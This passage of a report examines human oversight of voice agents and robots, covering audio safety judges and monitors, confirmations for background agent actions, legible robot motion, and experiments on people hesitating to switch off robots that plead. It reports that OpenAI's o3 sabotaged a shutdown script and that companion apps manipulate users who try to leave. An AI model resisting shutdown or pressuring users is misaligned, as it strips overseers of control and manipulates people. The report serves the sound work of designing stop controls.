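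With perfect transcripts, a text-only Llama model's score dropped by 0.457. With transcripts from the speech recogniser Whisper, it dropped by only about 0.28, even though the larger version of Whisper got fewer than 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe think this is because a few words can make a dialogue unsafe, and a small error can remove them. For example, a transcript that turns "don't charge it" into "do charge it" has only one word wrong.

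Giving the judge the sound as well doesn't reliably solve this. It helped some of the models in Ivry and Watanabe's test and made others worse. *ParaS2S* (2025), which treats human listeners as the standard, found that audio models used as judges tend to guess the tone from the words. Its developers trained their own judge on the same sentences spoken in different styles, so that it couldn't tell the tone from the words alone.

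### Safety tests based on sound

In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to risks that only the sound reveals. In one example, a child asks how to drill holes in a wall. The request would be harmless from an adult, but here the model should mention that the speaker sounds like a child and send them to a grown-up. The researchers told every model beforehand that the right answer might depend on the voice or the background. They also gave text models the same requests with the missing fact written out, such as "The speaker is a child".

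| Cue in the sound | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Best text model, told in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's voice | 0.0% | 39.5% | 92.5% |
| Agitated voice | 0.0% | 16.3% | 88.8% |
| Slurred speech | 2.7% | 76.1% | 100.0% |
| Child in the background | 0.0% | 42.5% | 99.5% |

The percentages show how often a model mentioned the risk and then warned the speaker or declined. A cautious answer that didn't mention the cue earned no credit, so the percentages may understate how careful the models were.

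The leading models could usually identify the cue when the researchers asked about it directly, but they didn't always act on it. For example, they could identify the speaker as a child but still explained the drill. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will act on a cue just because it can detect it. The results also varied by situation and model. When someone raised a sensitive subject while other people were audible nearby, Gemini 3 Pro warned the speaker or held back 94.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o-Audio.

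Most of the voices were synthetic, but using human recordings of the same scripts changed the average scores by only about three percentage points. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-Live, which is much newer than GPT-4o-Audio. A text model graded the replies, so the test is a better measure of what models hear than of how they sound. Responding to a voice also carries risks, such as insulting someone whose disability makes their speech sound slurred by refusing to tell them how to start their car.

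A separate monitor can detect such cues without relying on the conversational model. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes one with two parts. One analyses the waveform for sounds such as screams, a child's voice or an imitation of a public figure, and the other transcribes the speech and checks the words. The monitor then combines the results using rules for the situation, because a child's voice may be harmless by itself but alarming alongside sexual content. Kang and colleagues report accuracy 15% higher than Gemini 3's, with about half the delay. They designed one of the test collections themselves, but also used collections from other groups. Attackers can also hide instructions in sounds or images, which a check on the main speaker's words may miss.

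### Following work in the background

Monitoring only the conversation, even perfectly, would miss a mistake that another model makes silently. For example, GPT-Live may be chatting with a customer about their holiday while a second model submits a claim for the wrong item. OpenAI warns developers that interrupting the voice does not stop the second model's work. The second model may also finish without the customer hearing the result.

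OpenAI therefore advises developers to separately track the transcript, the audio that played and the progress of the background work. Suppose the customer interrupts while the agent is saying the claim has gone through. The transcript may contain the full sentence, the playback record shows that the customer heard half of it, and the insurer's database shows whether the claim exists.

A useful log also gives every action an identification number and every change to the request a version number. If the customer asks to claim for the laptop and then says, "Actually, just the phone", the phone claim becomes version 2 of the request. The software can then discard a late result about the laptop before the agent announces it. It also has to check the version again right before submitting anything, because discarding the result of a submitted claim doesn't withdraw the claim. If the connection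 fails during submission, the software can look up the action's number before trying again, to avoid filing the same claim twice.

Before an action that is hard to undo, the customer should confirm the exact item and amount. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* gives the example of an appointment, where changing the date cancels any earlier confirmation. It also notes that "yes" may answer a previous question, which is a good reason to put a button on the screen. The program that submits the claim has to enforce the rule, because the voice model could refuse aloud while the claim still goes through.

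Too many confirmations would be tiresome, so it helps to limit what the second model can do. OpenAI's sample code for connecting GPT-Live to Codex, its coding agent, lets Codex read a project but not change it, and never asks for approval. This is reasonable because a wrong answer about the code does much less damage than a wrong edit.

There is little evidence on how people experience confirmations. In *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), German-speaking employees filled in a business travel request with a text chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot acted as soon as it had enough information, and for the rest it asked for confirmation first. Among the 462 people analysed, the groups' ratings of trust, autonomy, transparency, ease of use and usefulness showed a barely significant difference when combined (p = 0.047), but no single rating differed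 significantly. People who were asked first didn't find the chatbot noticeably harder to use or feel more in control. The researchers didn't measure whether confirmations helped anyone catch a mistake, which is the main reason to have them.

A short summary on the screen would also help the insurance customer, such as "Phone claim, $600. Waiting for your approval. Nothing submitted yet." The software should write it from the insurer's records, because the voice model may be wrong about what has happened. If the customer presses "cancel", the summary should show "cancelling" until the insurer's system confirms the work has stopped. ChatGPT already shows cards about the weather and sports during voice conversations, so it could also show one about a running task. A customer on an ordinary phone would need a text message instead.

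### The case for live interaction

Thinking Machines Lab argues that live interaction helps people stay involved. It says AI companies focus on agents that work alone for long periods, and that people get pushed out "because the interface has no room for them", even when the work still needs them. Users can rarely explain everything they want at the start. If they can watch, talk and interrupt during the work, they can share more of what they know with the model and understand more of what it is doing. The company compares using today's chatbots to settling an important disagreement by email.

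The argument makes sense for the insurance claim. A customer who hears "I'm filling in the claim for the laptop" can object within seconds, rather than having to spot the mistake among everything else on a finished form an hour later.

In Thinking Machines Lab's system, too, the customer may be talking to one model while another does the work. A live conversation also gives up some advantages of writing. The company cites Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 essay *Grounding in Communication* on the benefits of sharing a setting, receiving a message as the other person produces it, and being able to speak at the same time. The essay also lists being able to review a message later and to revise it before sending, both of which are possible in letters but not in phone calls. Someone supervising an AI agent needs to be able to reread what it did as well as interrupt it.

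The company's published results show that its model responds quickly and handles interruptions well. To test safety, the company gave the model harmful requests from the HarmBench collection as text, and the model refused 99.0% of them. These results don't measure whether people notice and correct the model's mistakes.

An experiment could test whether a live voice helps people catch an AI system's errors. Researchers could plant errors in the background work, such as a claim for the wrong item, and randomly assign people to a live voice, a live voice with a task summary on the screen, a text chat with a log, or an agent that works alone and reports at the end. They would count how many errors people stopped before the system submitted anything, how often people stopped correct work, and how accurately they could later describe what the system had done. If 50% of people caught an error in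 one group and 65% in another, the study would need about 174 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It should run for several weeks, because people may listen closely to the first claim but hardly at all by the twentieth. Thinking Machines Lab's argument would gain strong support if people with a live voice caught more errors than those with the text log, and continued to do so throughout the study.

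## Predicting and stopping a machine with a body or a face

Somebody sitting next to a robot arm may have less than a second to move their hand out of its way, whereas a customer may have minutes to notice a mistake in an insurance claim. The person next to the arm therefore needs to know where it is going before it gets there, and to be able and willing to stop it if it is going to the wrong place.

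### Predictable and legible motion

Suppose a home robot is about to pick up one of two cups, one of which holds the owner's hot tea. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. The robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal, in this case which cup the robot will pick up, can infer it early and confidently.

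People generally expect an efficient path, so the most predictable reach is a straight line. But straight reaches towards two neighbouring cups look much the same at first. If the hand swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner that it is going for the right-hand cup, although someone who already knew the goal wouldn't have expected the swing.

The researchers' formula assumes that the observer expects the robot to avoid wasted effort. If the hand started at S and has reached Q, the probability that it is heading for goal G is

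P(G | path so far) = P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + C\*(Q→G) − C\*(S→G)]) / Z

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. C is the cost of the path so far, C\* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points, and Z makes the goals' probabilities add up to one. The expression in square brackets is the detour, the extra cost of reaching G by way of Q instead of directly. A bigger detour makes the goal less likely.

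Suppose each cup is 50 centimetres from the hand, the cups are 60 centimetres apart, both seem equally likely at first, and every 10 centimetres of movement costs one unit. If the hand moves 10 centimetres straight towards the right-hand cup, the detour for that cup is zero. The left-hand cup is now 48.2 centimetres away, so going there would mean a detour of 8.2 centimetres, or 0.82 units. The probability of the right-hand cup is

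1 / (1 + exp(−0.82)) = 69%

If the hand instead moves 10 centimetres straight to the right, the detours are 0.47 units for the right-hand cup and 1.66 for the left-hand one, and the probability of the right-hand cup rises to 77%. The observer learns more from the same amount of movement, but the whole reach is almost 5 centimetres longer.

To test the distinction, Dragan and colleagues showed people videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a person moving towards one of two targets. Some viewers knew the target and rated how well the movement matched their expectations. Others stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the target. Exaggerated movements revealed the target sooner but matched expectations less well, which confirmed that the two qualities can conflict.

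Exaggerating a robot's movement helps people infer its goal, but only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far a movement could stray from the expected one. People inferred the goal better within that limit, but movements beyond it confused them and made them less confident about what the robot intended. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) had people work with a physical robot, and the results suggest that motion designed to reveal the robot's goal improves joint performance and people's trust and comfort.

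The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception. If the robot moves its hand 10 centimetres straight forward, between the cups, the probability stays at 50%, but if it first veers left, the wrong cup looks more likely. Newer methods generate movements with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a path step by step. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) notes that such methods can adjust a movement continuously from ambiguous to distinct, so whoever controls that setting decides how much a bystander can tell about the robot's goal.

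Choosing the right setting automatically is difficult. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier method, Legibility Diffuser, for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and making developers tune the exaggeration by hand. With a single cup on the table, the swing to the right would be unnecessary. The method in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) also assumes a finite set of possible targets, as the cup example does. In a real kitchen, the robot might be reaching for the cup, the spoon or the crumbs beside it, and an observer who hasn't thought of the crumbs can't infer that they are the target.

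When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and software assists, the software has to infer the person's goal, such as which cup to pick up. *Legible Shared Autonomy* proposes that the arm's movement should show the software's guess, and that the amount of control the software takes over should show its confidence in that guess. The person can then correct a wrong guess before the arm grasps the wrong cup.

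### Lights, gestures and words

A robot can also announce its next move. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. They had 210 people recruited online each watch ten short videos of Spot turning, starting to move, passing a pedestrian or meeting one at a crossing. Spot gave no signal, leaned or gestured with its body, showed lights, displayed text such as "TURNING LEFT", or spoke the same words. Viewers then predicted its next move from six answers, including "other".

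| Signal | Correct predictions | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement | about 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | about 58% | – |
| Speech | about 82% | above 5.5 |
| Text | about 88% | above 5.5 |

Without a signal, people did no better than chance, yet they rated their confidence above the middle of the scale. Body movement tripled their accuracy but left them slightly less confident. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a bystander has understood a robot. Trust also hardly varied between signals, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

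Text and speech did better partly because of the test's design, since a viewer who reads "TURNING LEFT" only has to pick "Turn left" from the list. Their lead would shrink on a noisy street or where people don't read English. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may make these signals seem more effective than they are.

*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared seeing a robot on video with meeting it in person. The robot was a wheeled base with a strip of lights. In half the trials it also carried NAO, a small humanoid robot that looked, pointed and spoke. The robot signalled five messages: normal operation, a request for attention, an upcoming left turn, an error, and an obstacle it couldn't get past. The researchers showed videos to 100 people online and the robot itself to 139 visitors at the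 Deutsches Museum in Munich.

People understood NAO better than the lights, especially when it announced a turn. Both methods did worse in the museum than online, and the drop was larger for the lights, even though screens and room dividers shielded the museum visitors from distractions. The drop could be larger still in a warehouse.

The lights worked reasonably well for a simple state such as an error, so Schreiter and colleagues recommend using lights to show the robot's status and speech combined with gesture to show its intentions. The design also put the lights at a disadvantage, because a pulsing red light stood for both an error and an obstacle. NAO could ask people to clear the way, but a bystander who saw only the red light would know that something was wrong without knowing whether to move a box or call a technician.

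### When the signal and the plan come from different components

In both studies, people had scripted the signals or triggered them by remote control. A robot that chooses its own actions may have separate components for talking and moving. In 2025, the American robotics company Figure described such a division in its Helix system. A vision-language model, which processes pictures and words together, interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second. A smaller network sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

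If a developer has the larger model announce "I'm taking the water", the announcement reflects how that model interpreted the scene, but the smaller network may still close the robot's hand around the tea. GPT-Live-1 similarly confirmed requests that it never passed on, but with a robot, the bystander's hand may be in the way.

Bystanders may not treat contradictory signals from a machine as a warning. In some of Cohen and colleagues' videos, the signals conflicted. For example, the text announced a right turn while the body leaned left. Viewers were less confident than when the signals agreed, and their confidence dropped more when body movement contradicted an explicit signal than when two explicit signals conflicted. But they were no less confident than when there was no signal, and their trust fell only slightly. Many people evidently relied on one of the signals.

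Developers therefore have to choose between words, which people understand best but which may not match what the robot does, and motion, which is harder to interpret but shows where the robot has actually moved. One compromise is to generate a spoken announcement from the movement commands the robot is about to carry out, and to delay the movement until people have had time to hear the announcement. If the plan changes, the robot has to stop and announce the new one. This would make the robot slower, which may be acceptable near people but a nuisance elsewhere.

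### Switching off a clever, friendly robot

A person who correctly predicts a robot's move still has to act on the prediction. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) measured how long people take to switch off a robot they have just worked with. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable cat-like face. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. Depending on the group, iCat suggested good or poor moves, and either politely asked to make a suggestion or insisted that it was its turn.

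The participants knew from the start that they would have to switch iCat off and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, iCat began to beg. The switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as it turned, like the dying computer HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, after these average delays:

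| | Disagreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so nearly all of the delay came before people touched it. But only eight people met the clever, agreeable robot, and their times varied so much that the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 54 seconds. The measured time also included iCat's begging, so some people may just have been listening. Others may have been sensibly reluctant to destroy something permanently. The robot begged in every group, so the experiment can't show how much the begging mattered.

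### A robot that objects

*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) isolated the effect of a robot's objection to being switched off. The study analysed data from 85 people, nearly all of them students, who each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the robot NAO. With some participants NAO was sociable, telling jokes and saying it was looking forward to its birthday, while with the others it kept strictly to the task. A voice on a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For half of them, NAO objected, saying it was scared and pleading, "Please do not switch me off!"

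When the NAO robot objected to being switched off, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. Whether the robot acted sociably made no significant difference to this choice.

The 14 people who left NAO on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Three pointed out that the choice was theirs, two wanted to see whether the conversation would go on, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by the outburst.

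Participants who did switch NAO off also took longer if it had objected. Horstmann and colleagues started timing only after the robot had finished speaking, which avoids one of the problems in the iCat experiment.

| | NAO stayed silent | NAO objected |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused conversation | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| Sociable conversation | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |

The researchers had expected the sociable robot to cause the longest delay. They suggest that the machinelike robot's sudden show of fear puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it. That is plausible, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and a few very slow people may have raised the average. People with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about the same time whether or not the robot objected.

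The participants also had trouble with the button. NAO shuts down only if the user holds its button, and a short press produces a status report instead. Of the 71 people who tried to switch it off, 35 needed more than one attempt, including eight who needed between four and seven. Eleven participants needed help from the experimenter. Far more people decided to switch the robot off but failed on the first try than gave in to its plea, which thirteen did.

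### When the experimenter has given an order

Participants in that experiment were allowed to leave NAO on, so doing so wasn't disobedience. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) instead told 106 students beforehand to turn NAO off when the task was over. As each student was about to do so, NAO said it was afraid of the dark and asked them not to. Thirty-five of the students (33%) left it on.

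Őrsi and colleagues' figure matches Horstmann and colleagues' 30%, but the two aren't directly comparable because Őrsi and colleagues included people who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do. These people went ahead after the experimenter assured them that switching NAO off was safe and wouldn't harm it. Much of the reluctance was therefore uncertainty that another person could resolve with a sentence of reassurance, but an owner alone at home with a robot would have nobody to ask.

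The researchers also varied how students related to the robot. Some supervised NAO as it crossed a board of tiles, some worked with it as equals, and some only talked to it. Supervisors were about as likely as the others to leave it on, but those who turned it off did so faster, and those who left it on took longer to decide. People with more positive attitudes to robots were more likely to leave it on, as were people whom the request had made tense. Every student heard the plea, so this study can't show how many would have left a silent robot on.

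The iCat result shows how much the circumstances matter. If a third of people would refuse in any circumstances, the chance that all 38 would obey would be less than one in a million. Bartneck and colleagues gave the order at the moment of switching off, when it was harder to overlook or reinterpret, whereas Őrsi and colleagues gave theirs before the game began.

### Agents that resist on a screen

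Companion apps that try to keep users from leaving are a milder version of the pleading robot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, where a language model played the user, some replies ignored the user's goodbye, and others suggested that the user couldn't leave without the companion's consent. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that the apps of five of the six companies used such tactics. A user can still close the app, so these tactics usually just waste some time. An agent that ignored "stop" while spending the user's money would do more harm.

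A language-model agent may also interfere with the shutdown itself. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut down its computer partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, which was possible because it had access to the script. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of shutdown resistance was roughly 16%, well below the rates in scenarios that researchers designed to pressure models.

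These tests have no human operator who might hesitate, and the robot experiments have no model that might resist. A persuasive agent could cause both problems at once by pleading with its user while it keeps working.

### How far the robot experiments carry over

Nothing bad happened if a participant left iCat or NAO running. A person whose robot was about to spill boiling water on a child would probably press the button sooner. The participants were also mostly young people in a university building, where they could assume the researchers had everything under control.

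However, an owner who has lived with a robot for a year may find it harder to switch off than the participants did, since few of them are likely to have known the robot beforehand. Kim argues in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety* that an operator's critical distance shrinks with use. One of Kim's studies followed 234 university students in Singapore and found that habitual use of AI predicted deeper attachment later. The post also says a survey of 301 American adults shows that use comes before closeness, but a survey taken at a single time can't establish which came first.

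Training might help, because a factory worker who has practised an emergency stop already knows what the button does and whether pressing it is allowed. The experiments measured what untrained people do when a robot surprises them, so the results are more relevant to homes, shops and hospitals than to factories.

### Designing a stop control

Factory workers have long been able to stop a machine without negotiating with it. The international standard ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop be available at all times and override every other function, and that releasing the button not restart the machine. People who program an industrial robot at close range often hold a three-position switch. The robot can move only while they keep the switch in the middle position, and it stops if they let go or clench their hand in alarm.

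Software agents need the same separation. A spoken "stop" goes to the model, and *The Law of Stop* points out that an instruction is only one more factor in a model's output. That output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model and that program's permissions. A stop button for the insurance agent should therefore act on the program and withdraw its access to the claims system, whatever the persona is saying at the time.

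The developer should also silence the voice and freeze the face as soon as somebody reaches for the control, because a robot's pleading can still put people off even when the control bypasses the persona. NAO's button worked regardless of what the robot said, and 13 people chose not to use it. The best evidence for silencing the robot comes from Horstmann and colleagues' silent group, in which only 1 of 42 people left it on. Their experiment also counts against simply giving a robot a colder personality, because people took longest to switch off the task-focused robot when it objected. The button should work at a single press, and a label could state that stopping does no damage and erases nothing, if that is true. The experimenter's reassurance in Őrsi and colleagues' study suggests that such a label would help, though the study didn't compare people who were reassured with people who weren't.

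Researchers have also tried making the shutdown less unpleasant. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws while an industrial robot arm leaned in as if it were interested, and then asked them to turn it off. For half of them, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of these 20 students described this in words such as "dying" or "lifeless". For the other half, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the motors switched off. Three of those 20 used such words, and most described the arm as going to sleep or returning to its place.

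A gentler ending might make people more willing to switch a robot off next time, but Oberlender and Erel didn't measure hesitation. It could also make them less willing, because the students rated the folding arm as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive than the collapsing one, and people had hesitated longest over switching off the iCat that was clever and agreeable.

The slow fold is also unsuitable for an emergency, because the motors run until it finishes. A robot could have one control for the end of the day and another that stops it at once. Even the emergency control can't always cut the power immediately, since a two-legged robot may fall on the person who pressed the button, and an arm without brakes may drop what it is holding. Such machines need a stop that first moves them to a safe position, run by a simple program that the conversational model can't change. The robot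 shouldn't close its eyes or look asleep until that program has cut the power to the motors, because somebody may think it is safe to reach past it.
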